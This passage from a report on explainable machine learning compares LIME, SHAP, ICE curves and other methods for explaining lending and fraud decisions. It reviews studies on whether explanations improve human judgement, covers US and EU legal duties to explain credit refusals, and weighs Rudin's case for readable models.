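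The most worrying result concerned an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see this coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not, even though the coefficient caused the error. The researchers found the same effect when they repeated the experiment with lower prices.

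The other two experiments suggest that people were paying attention to the coefficients instead of the apartment. When a note pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. People who saw the coefficients also corrected the model better when they wrote down their own estimates before seeing it. A lender could likewise ask loan officers to record their own view of an application before showing them the model's prediction and the reasons for it.

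### Fraud analysts at work

The tests closest to real decisions used professionals. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three fraud analysts to accept or decline payments to an online retailer. All the payments were hard for the retailer's model to classify, and half were fraudulent.

The analysts were right 62.0% of the time when they saw only the details of each payment. Their accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as chance, when they also saw the model's risk score. Adding an explanation raised it to 58.6% with LIME and 59.7% with SHAP, but neither improvement over the score alone was statistically significant. One feature appeared in 89.7% of LIME's explanations, so it was little help in telling one payment from another.

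Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. Only 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, and the analysts could pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The researchers measured performance mainly in money. Accuracy alone would be a poor guide, because at this rate of fraud someone who approved every payment would be right about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. The researchers counted a missed fraud as nearly four times as costly as a wrongly blocked sale of the same value.

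They also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, and TreeInterpreter are both methods for explaining models built from decision trees. The times include ten minutes for each payment passed to a senior colleague.

| What the analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Frauds caught | Average time |
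|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 38.4% | 67 seconds |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 40.5% | 66 seconds |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 38.7% | 58 seconds |
| With random features | 9.0% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

None of the genuine methods reduced losses compared with the score alone. LIME had the highest losses in the table, but the difference from the score alone could have been due to chance. The explanations' clearest drawback was that they slowed the analysts. The slowdown was significant for TreeSHAP, for TreeInterpreter, and for the three genuine methods taken together.

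The explanations made the analysts more confident. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but they still passed about as many payments to senior colleagues as before.

Neither study can rule out a modest benefit, because only three analysts took part and they went through the conditions in sequence, so they may have become more practised or more tired. Settling how much explanations help on average will require a larger set of studies.

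### What the combined studies show

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people chose between two answers, one of them correct. Haag excluded experiments that gave the same people more than one kind of help, so the fraud studies would not have qualified. Haag reports the results in standard deviations of people's performance so that different tasks can be compared.

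People who had both an AI prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, in a comparison of about 4,600 participants. They did only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the prediction alone, in a comparison of about 7,700. If performance follows a bell curve, a gap of 0.09 means that a randomly chosen person with the explanation would beat a randomly chosen person with only the prediction about 52.5% of the time.

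Even that estimate may be too high. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with the highest risk it was 0.28. Explanations that list the features behind a prediction, as LIME and SHAP do, had an average advantage of 0.11. Examples and counterfactuals (which describe a change that would alter the prediction) did no better, and the differences between the types of explanation were small enough to be due to chance.

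The best current estimate is that nearly all the benefit comes from the prediction and very little from the explanation. This is an average, and some tasks may differ. It covers only how often people chose the right answer, not whether an explanation would help a refused applicant decide whether to appeal or what to change before applying again. Haag excluded tests of whether people could predict a model's output, so the estimate does not contradict the gain that Hase and Bansal found on census data.

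Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest a reason why explanations help so little. They re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and compared people working with an AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This is a harder test than Haag's, because the explanation has to do more than improve on the prediction alone.

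When people had explanations but never learned the correct answers, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When they had explanations and learned the correct answer after each case, the result was 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. Berger and colleagues think feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

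This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. Only 24 results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, compared with 148 from people who had explanations alone. No study randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the studies with feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

Feedback would also be hard to provide in lending. A loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

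### Trust without better judgement

The evidence that explanations increase trust is stronger than the evidence that they improve decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between an AI system's explainability and its users' trust. More trust is useful only if people trust the system in the right cases. In the experiment reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations made participants feel they understood the system better and trust it more, which partly explained why they also accepted more of its wrong advice. Participants who trusted the system more also rejected less of its good advice, but the two effects cancelled out, so trust did not significantly improve overall performance.

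Extra trust can improve the results while making people worse at catching mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is correct on 80 of 100 applications, and a loan officer accepts 70% of its recommendations without being able to tell the correct ones from the wrong ones. The officer accepts 56 correct recommendations and overrides 6 wrong ones, for 62 correct decisions. If a persuasive explanation raises the acceptance rate to 90% for correct and wrong recommendations alike, the officer makes 74 correct decisions but catches only 2 of the model's 20 mistakes. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation worked, although it didn't help the officer tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

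It therefore matters whether unfaithful explanations can persuade people as well as faithful ones. The fraud analysts were less confident when shown random or irrelevant features than when shown genuine explanations, and they rated the information they had much lower. But their decisions were about as good either way. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found something similar when it re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts. Highlighting words with LIME improved their accuracy, but so did highlighting words at random, perhaps because any highlighting made them read more carefully.

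If random words produce the same benefit, that benefit cannot depend on whether the explanation is faithful to the model. Wrong explanations can still do harm, however. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), an experiment with 136 people, found that incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on an AI and how well they performed with it. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that explanations can be used to manipulate people into trusting biased models.

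The fraud analysts probably noticed the fake explanations because the features made no sense, not because they could tell how the model worked. An unfaithful explanation that used sensible features would be much harder to spot. For example, LIME sometimes ranks tenure above amount for the lending applicant. A loan officer would have no reason to doubt that a long-standing customer is a good risk, and might approve a similar application from another long-standing customer whose collateral was too weak.

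## Do laws on automated decisions accept an approximate explanation?

In the United States and the European Union, people refused credit have a legal right to an explanation. The rules set requirements for the explanation itself and do not mention LIME, ICE curves or partial dependence plots, so a lender that uses one of these methods has to work out whether the result meets those requirements.

The lender approved the applicant in the running example. Suppose instead that the applicant's security were −0.3, which would lower the prediction to −3.84 and lead to a refusal. The lender would have approved a loan below 0.032, or the same loan with security of 0 or more, but no change in tenure would have led to approval.

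### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in the U.S. Code (2021), entitles every refused applicant to a statement of reasons. *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B, normally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons, so a lender cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

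The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender not leave out a principal reason. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can just write "length of residence". The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

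For the refused applicant, then, a true statement could consist of "loan amount" and "value of collateral", with no weights at all. Each method would supply these reasons:

| Method | Reasons for the refusal |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence plots | None (flat for amount and security, favourable for tenure) |
| ICE curves | Amount, security |
| LIME, default settings | Amount, security |
| LIME without bins, very small neighbourhood | Amount |
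| SHAP | Amount, security |

The default version of LIME gives amount and security weights of −0.40 each and tenure 0.20. The two largest weights are on the right two reasons, even though the fit is very poor. The version with a very small neighbourhood fits perfectly but leaves out security. So the fidelity score doesn't determine whether the stated reasons are true. This is an interpretation of the commentary, which does not mention surrogates.

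Sampling noise could also make the statement false. Default LIME occasionally gives tenure a negative weight, and a lender that listed every feature with a negative weight would then give tenure as a reason.

Even a true statement may not help the applicant much. Someone who was refused a small loan despite good collateral would get the same two reasons. After reading "loan amount", they would probably ask for an even smaller loan instead of the larger one they needed.

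The reasons must also come from the part of the process that led to the refusal. If an applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the commentary requires the lender to give reasons from the officer's review. Even a faithful LIME explanation of the model would not meet that requirement.

### Which reasons are the principal ones?

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a credit scoring system. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

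These two comparisons can disagree. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 5 for length of residence. The averages are 30 and 10 for all applicants, but 12 and 9 for those who only just passed. The applicant's larger shortfall is in income under the first comparison (20 points, against 5 for residence) but in residence under the second (4 points, against 2 for income). A lender that gave only one reason could therefore give either. Regulation B evidently allows some disagreement between methods.

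For a scorecard that adds up points, the comparison with all applicants gives the same numbers as SHAP with independent sampling, and LIME's default weights would usually put the factors in the same order. There is therefore a good case that SHAP and LIME are both "substantially similar" when the model is a sum.

The case is weaker when features interact. The lender's formula has no separate score for amount or security to compare with an average. SHAP creates separate scores by dividing the joint effect equally, which gives each feature −2. That seems a reasonable way to find the principal reasons here, but the commentary does not settle whether it is acceptable.

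### The withdrawn warning about post hoc explanations

The CFPB's Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. Lenders cannot use their failure to understand their own model as a defence. In a note on post hoc methods, the CFPB acknowledges that "such explanations approximate models" and adds that lenders must still be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

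On this reading, the law does not prohibit an approximate explanation, but the lender has to check it. Some checks are easy for a lender that can query its own model. To test whether collateral was a reason for the refusal, it can raise security to 0, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the prediction becomes positive. Checking that no reason is missing is harder, because some features matter only together. With 40 features, replacing each one and each pair with typical values takes 820 queries, but trying every combination would take about 1.1 trillion.

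The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), says the CFPB did not question the content or conclusions of any of them. The CFPB said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", in a passage quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

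Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 that is so similar to the 2022 circular that the number may be a mistake. Either way, the duty to give reasons does not depend on a circular. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on lenders.

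The duty to state reasons remains in the Act and in Regulation B. The CFPB amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not concern the statement of reasons. One of them removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory because of its effect on a protected group. A lender whose model used an applicant's district as a proxy for ethnicity would still have to name the district if it was a principal reason for a refusal.

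US courts have given less guidance on methods. The CFPB circular quotes two appeals court decisions, from 1983 and 2004. Both concern the purpose of the notice, and both predate LIME.

### The procedure "actually applied" in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. The right can also apply to a company that only calculates a credit score. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2023 that the score itself counts as the decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

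In February 2025, the CJEU explained what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit.

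The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The complexity of a model does not excuse a company from explaining it. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the real assessment differed from the one she had been shown, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had arrived at the real one.

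The ruling therefore allows some simplification, since a concise explanation has to leave things out, but that does not mean a company may describe a procedure it did not use. For example, LIME gives the refused applicant's amount and security equal weights. A lender that said it had "given these factors equal weighting" would be describing LIME's surrogate, which adds the two factors separately. In the model itself, the effect of one depends on the other. On a strict reading of "actually applied", the lender's statement would be false. This is also an interpretation, since the court did not consider LIME or any other explanation method.

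### How different data would have changed the result

The CJEU suggested a form of explanation close to an ICE curve. It said the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. The decision belongs to the Austrian court, and the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise presents this explanation as one that could be appropriate, not as a requirement.

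The refused applicant's ICE curves supply this information, because they show the thresholds of 0.032 for the amount and 0 for security.

LIME's default surrogate would give the wrong answer. It scores the applicant at −0.42, and removing the −0.40 for security raises the score only to −0.02, which is still a refusal. Using the same weights that gave the right reasons for a US notice, the lender would wrongly tell the applicant that better collateral alone would have made no difference. In fact, it would have raised the prediction to 4.16. A surrogate score as close to 0 as −0.02 could also change sign on another run.

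ICE curves can also lead to false statements. If the lender queries the model only at intervals of 0.5 and joins the points, the curve for security crosses 0 at about −0.26. The lender might then say that raising security from −0.3 to −0.25 would have been enough, when the model actually requires security of 0.

Treating the two changes as advice to follow together would be a more serious mistake. Because of the interaction, an applicant who reduced the loan to −0.8 and raised security to 0.3 would be refused again. The lender could prevent this by querying the model with both changes and telling the applicant that they are alternatives.

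Sometimes changing one feature is not enough to reverse a refusal. If a model requires both high income and high savings, an applicant with neither has two flat ICE curves. A lender could truthfully say that changing either feature alone would not have altered the result, but this would not give the applicant a reason for the refusal. The lender would have to vary both features together, which the court's wording allows because it refers to a variation in the data, not in one item.

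The woman in the Austrian case could not test what Dun & Bradstreet had told her. A court-appointed expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. The CJEU did not adopt this proposal as a minimum. It ruled that if a company claims some of the information is a trade secret or contains other people's protected data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. In a case involving a lender, the authority or court could then compare the explanation with the model.

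### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation. According to the text reproduced in *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, it applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even if the decision is not solely automated.

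Article 86 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. The EU then amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the requirements for several kinds of high-risk system, including those that assess creditworthiness, will now apply from 2 December 2027.

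It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed along with the main requirements for high-risk systems. The article gives a right to the affected person and is in a different chapter from those requirements. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponement as covering the provisions that define the legal framework for such systems. An applicant refused in December 2026 could rely on the GDPR with more certainty.

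Once Article 86 applies, ICE curves or LIME could help identify the main elements of a decision, with the same risks of error as before. None of the methods can explain the system's role in the decision, because they describe only the model. If a loan officer saw the prediction of −3.84 and refused the loan, the lender would need a record of whether the officer had reviewed the application independently or followed the model.

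## When is LIME the right choice for an individual decision?

LIME is a good choice when someone who can only query the model wants a short list of reasons for one prediction, and those reasons could come from many features, words or image patches. The listed reasons are candidates to check with further queries. For most other questions about a decision, a different method gives a more direct answer, often with less computation.

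### Choosing by the question

Molnar and colleagues warn against assuming that one method suits every purpose. They advise analysts to state in detail what they want to know before they start, because these methods produce results that look meaningful for any model, even when something is wrong. The query counts below assume 1,000 cases and 20 grid points.

| Question | Method | Model queries |
|---|---|---|
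| How does the average prediction change with a feature? | PDP | 20,000 per feature |
| How do predictions change with a feature that is correlated with others? | ALE plot | 2,000 per feature |
| What would this person's prediction be if one feature changed? | ICE curve | 20 per feature |
| Which few of many features, words or patches mattered most here? | LIME | 5,000 for a table or text, 1,000 for an image |
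| What is the smallest change that would reverse this decision? | Counterfactual explanation | About 27 per feature, far more for joint changes |
| How does a tree-based model's prediction divide among its features? | Exact SHAP | None, but the program needs the trees |

In *Towards better understanding of complex machine learning models using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a study of credit default, Kłosok and Chlebus (2020) suggest plotting PDPs for only a few selected features when there are hundreds, because the work of producing a PDP must be repeated for each one.

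LIME also takes many queries, 5,000 in a default run. For a table with 40 features, a full set of ICE curves takes 800, and replacing each feature and each pair of features with typical values takes 820. The replacement test takes fewer queries than a default run of LIME for any table with up to 99 features, and it has no sampling noise. LIME is worth running when there are more features than that, or when several features would each be enough on their own to produce the decision, so that changing one or two of them makes no difference.

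Exact SHAP values normally take too many queries to be practical, but if a model is built from decision trees, a program can calculate them from the trees' splits. A lender that owns such a model therefore has little reason to use LIME to rank features. An outsider who can only submit applications can't calculate SHAP values this way because they can't see the splits. Even exact SHAP values don't show whether raising a feature's value would help.

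### What LIME adds to a partial dependence plot

A PDP is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why one succeeded and another failed. LIME fits its surrogate to one applicant and weighs all the features together. With a narrow kernel and no penalty, LIME ranked the lending applicant's features correctly, which the PDPs had not done.

As the lending example showed, LIME loses this advantage when a threshold lies near the case or when the kernel is wide, which it is by default for tables with many columns.

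LIME also has no advantage if the surrogate is wrong about the case itself. In *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, Hall (2018) simulated data in which only four of twelve features affected the outcome, trained a model made of many decision trees, and used LIME to explain a low, a medium and a high prediction.

| Case | Model's prediction | Surrogate's prediction | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
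| Low | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Middling | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| High | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

Suppose these were risks of default and a lender refused anyone above 0.4. For the middle case, LIME's weights would add up to a risk above 0.4, and so to a refusal, even though the model had approved the loan.

The surrogate's prediction was close to the model's for the high case, but the surrogate gave its largest weight to a feature that was pure noise. Hall notes that either LIME or the model could be at fault, since the model may have learned to use the noise. An analyst could begin to find out which by changing only that feature and querying the model again. A small error at the case is therefore necessary, but the individual weights still need checking.

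### The smallest change that would reverse the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. In Rudin's example, an applicant would have qualified for a loan if they had owed $1,000 less. The textbook chapter *Local Model-Agnostic Methods* classes these explanations as example-based because they present an altered case, whereas LIME and Shapley values divide a prediction among the features.

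Either raising security by 0.3 or cutting the amount by just over 0.768 would reverse the decision for the refused version of the lending applicant. A program that looks for the smallest change would return only the change in security. But an applicant with nothing more to pledge could not use it, and might have accepted a smaller loan.

Rudin makes the same objection with an applicant who could qualify for a loan either by reducing debt by $5,000 and increasing savings by 50%, or by getting a job that pays $500 more per week. The more useful explanation is the one that is easier for this person to follow, but lenders rarely know what is easy for each applicant, and that may change once someone starts trying. Listing the alternatives would meet much of this objection if there were only a few, but would not help if there were dozens.

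It is easy to find a change in one feature that flips the decision. Twenty queries along an ICE curve narrow the threshold to a gap between two values, and seven more, each halving the gap, locate it to within 0.001. Changes to several features at once are harder to find. A grid of 20 values for each of two features takes 400 queries, so checking all 780 pairs of 40 features takes 312,000. Software therefore has to take shortcuts, which may miss the smallest change.

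A counterfactual is much better than LIME for someone who wants to reverse a refusal, because LIME's weights do not show where the threshold is. However, a counterfactual is less informative about why the applicant was refused. "You needed security of 0" is true, but it doesn't show that weak collateral counted against this applicant only because the loan was large.

### Rudin's case for readable models

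Rudin would have organisations use readable models for high-stakes decisions, which would avoid the choice between these methods. A readable model provides an exact explanation of its own decisions.

The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Rudin calls it a myth that this is necessarily so, at least for tables whose features have a clear meaning, and offers three pieces of evidence:

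- In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Readable models predicted just as well, and one of them won the FICO Recognition Prize.
- In data from Broward County, Florida, three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.
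- In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms run on the same data differed by at most 1%. Reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions by more than that.

The comparison with COMPAS is the weakest of the three as evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. It does show that a secret and complicated tool can have no advantage over a very simple one. Complexity also creates problems that accuracy tests miss. For example, if clerks make mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

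Rudin also gives a theoretical reason to expect accurate, readable models. A limited amount of data usually allows many different models to predict almost equally well, and the larger this set is, the more likely it is to include one that people can read. This makes such a model plausible but doesn't guarantee that one exists for a particular problem.

An explainable boosting machine (EBM) might be a readable alternative in the lending example. A model that only adds up one curve per feature could not reproduce the lender's formula, because amount and security matter only in combination. An EBM can also add charts for pairs of features, so it could match the formula exactly with one curve for tenure and one chart for amount and security. The approved applicant's explanation would be 0.16 from the curve and 4.00 from the chart, and producing it would not require altered copies or a kernel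 width.

### The accuracy gap on tables

Recent evidence is less favourable to readable models than Rudin's examples. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, which they had selected by hand from 1,053. They used Elo ratings, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning ten comparisons out of eleven. These are the results after tuning each kind of model and combining several versions of it:

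| Model | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM (readable) | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear (readable) | 919 | 30.6% |

LightGBM's lead of 240 points means it would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. The difference in error is much less dramatic, and moving from a linear model to an EBM gains more than moving from an EBM to a neural network. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM were almost level, at 1202 and 1206, but CatBoost, another tree-based model, reached 1432.

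The gap has since widened. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a model pretrained to make predictions from new tables. Its strongest version leads every model outside its family by over 200 points on the same benchmark.

Other comparisons found little or no gap. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and concluded that there is no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), the EBM ranked ahead of XGBoost, a popular black-box model made of trees, on a set of datasets with numerical outcomes.

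*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. But its "large" category of neural networks starts at 150 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and its search ended in November 2024. The review is therefore good evidence about the networks that researchers in applied fields have typically used, but weak evidence about the best models now available.

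These results suggest that the best black boxes now predict better than readable models on most tabular datasets, usually by a modest amount. Whether the difference matters for a particular lender depends on its data. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which would at least show how large the gap is. A stronger proposal would forbid the black box if a readable model did equally well. The lender would have to try several kinds of readable model, because Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no outcomes.

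### Replies to Rudin

Even if every lender switched to a readable model, people already refused loans would still need explanations of the old models' decisions. A new model cannot provide them, because it may reach the same decision for different reasons.

Auditors, journalists and regulators cannot choose a company's model, and the company may not let them see inside it. If they can query it, they can use LIME and ICE curves. Rudin's objection that such explanations may be wrong still applies, but an auditor, unlike an applicant who has only a letter, can test a suspicion with further queries.

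Some models meant to be readable are also too large or irregular to read. Billa and colleagues limited their decision trees to six levels of questions because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes, though even six levels allow up to 127. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the charts in EBMs are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they know. Koike therefore allows only smooth, simple shapes. The resulting models are easier to read and about as accurate as additive models without feature pairs, but slightly less accurate than those with pairs.

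Rudin has a good answer to the problem of size for single decisions. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades". The whole list would fill pages, but a refused applicant needs to see only one condition they met, which would be an exact and sufficient reason. Similarly, a tree with 127 nodes can classify any one person with at most six questions. An irregular EBM is less satisfactory. It gives each applicant exact contributions, but nobody may be able to explain why a curve dips at that person's income.

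### Images, text and language models

The case for LIME is strongest for images and text, where black boxes are much more accurate than interpretable models and a curve for each pixel or word is of little use. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or throat, with typical parts from training images. It was about as accurate as the networks it was based on. Rudin gives no example of an interpretable language model.

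LIME usually alters text by deleting random words, which works badly for many language tasks. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary sentences may respond unpredictably to this fragment. The paper's method keeps some words and has a language model fill the gaps so that the sentence stays fluent. Half the new sentences are meant to keep the original classification and half to reverse it. The method uses 20 altered sentences per case, compared with LIME's default of 5,000, but a language model has to write each one.

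A test on 150 sentences checked whether LIME and an alternative method gave the highest weights to the words that people had marked as important. On a scale where 0.5 is a random order and 1 is perfect, LIME scored about 0.51 for film reviews and about 0.25 for ungrammatical sentences. The alternative scored 0.681 and 0.598.

These scores measure agreement with people, not with the classifier. The wolf classifier described earlier relied on snow, so a faithful explanation would have scored badly. Mihaila and colleagues used only correctly classified sentences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a classifier can be right for a strange reason. The method also gives priority to replacing words that seem important in advance, such as strongly emotional ones, and this could make an explanation look more sensible than the classifier is.

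Explaining text that a language model has written is harder still, because there is no single probability to record and the model may write something different each time. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) keeps the original answer fixed and uses a smaller, open model to measure how likely that answer is when parts of the prompt are missing. This greatly reduces the number of queries to the original model. However, the explanation's weights describe the smaller model, which may not rely on the same words as the original.

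*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts LIME to whole sentences, on the grounds that altering single words corrupts generated text too badly. There are only 1,024 ways to keep or remove the sentences in a ten-sentence prompt, so a program could try them all and eliminate the sampling noise. The explanation could then show which sentence mattered, but not which word in it.

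### A procedure for one decision

The following procedure uses LIME's weights as candidate explanations and tests them against the model's own outputs. The example is the approved applicant, with tenure 0.8, amount 0.8, security 0.3 and a prediction of 4.16.

1. **State the question.** Here it is which features, if different, would have led the lender to refuse the loan. If the applicant had asked only about a smaller loan, one ICE curve would have been enough.

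2. **Choose plausible inputs.** In the original example the features are independent, so any combination of values from −1 to 1 could belong to a real applicant. If they were correlated, the analyst should draw records from similar people, or label unusual combinations as hypothetical.

3. **Fit the surrogate.** With its default settings, LIME gives amount and security 0.40 each and tenure 0.20.

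4. **Check the error at the case.** The surrogate scores the applicant at 0.72, far from 4.16, and its R² is about 1%. The analyst should reject this fit. At a kernel width of 0.5 the score is 3.34, the R² is about 38%, and the weights are about 3.07 for amount and security and 0.20 for tenure. That is good enough for a list of candidates but not for predicting the effect of a change. Subtracting security's weight leaves 0.27, still an approval, when the model would refuse the applicant if security fell below 0.

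5. **Repeat with other seeds and widths.** A new seed requires 5,000 more queries. A new width requires none, because the analyst can reweight the outputs already collected. At a width of 0.5, the weights vary between runs by only 0.1 to 0.15, so tenure would practically never come first. Amount and security would swap places at random, and the analyst should report them as tied. Their weights fall from 3.07 to 0.70 when the width rises to 1, so the sizes are not worth reporting. Hall also recommends looking at the intercept, because unrealistic copies can distort it.

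6. **Confirm the top reasons by direct queries.** Four are enough here:

| Change | Prediction | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Security to −0.3 | −3.84 | Refuse |
| Amount to −0.8 | −3.84 | Refuse |
| Security to −0.3 and amount to −0.8 | 4.16 | Approve |
| Tenure to −0.8 | 3.84 | Approve |

The third query shows the interaction. Hall suggests adding such combinations to the surrogate by hand. If the analyst turns off LIME's binning and adds a term for the amount that applies only when security is at least 0, the surrogate matches the lender's formula exactly. The analyst needs an ICE curve for security to find that threshold. When there are many features, the analyst should also change the ones that LIME left out, even if only one at a time.

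7. **Report the limits.** The applicant could receive this statement: "We approved your application because you asked for a large loan and had good enough collateral. With security below 0, or an amount below −0.032, we would have refused it, if nothing else had changed. How long you have been a customer did not affect the decision." The analyst's file should add the settings, the R² and the error at the case, and note that the statement describes the lender's model and not the applicant's chances of repaying.

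With only three features, the analyst could have skipped steps 3 to 5, because three ICE curves and a grid for amount and security take 460 queries and lead to the same statement. If the lender used 600 features, testing every feature and every pair once would take 180,300 queries, so LIME's list would be a sensible way to decide which few to test.
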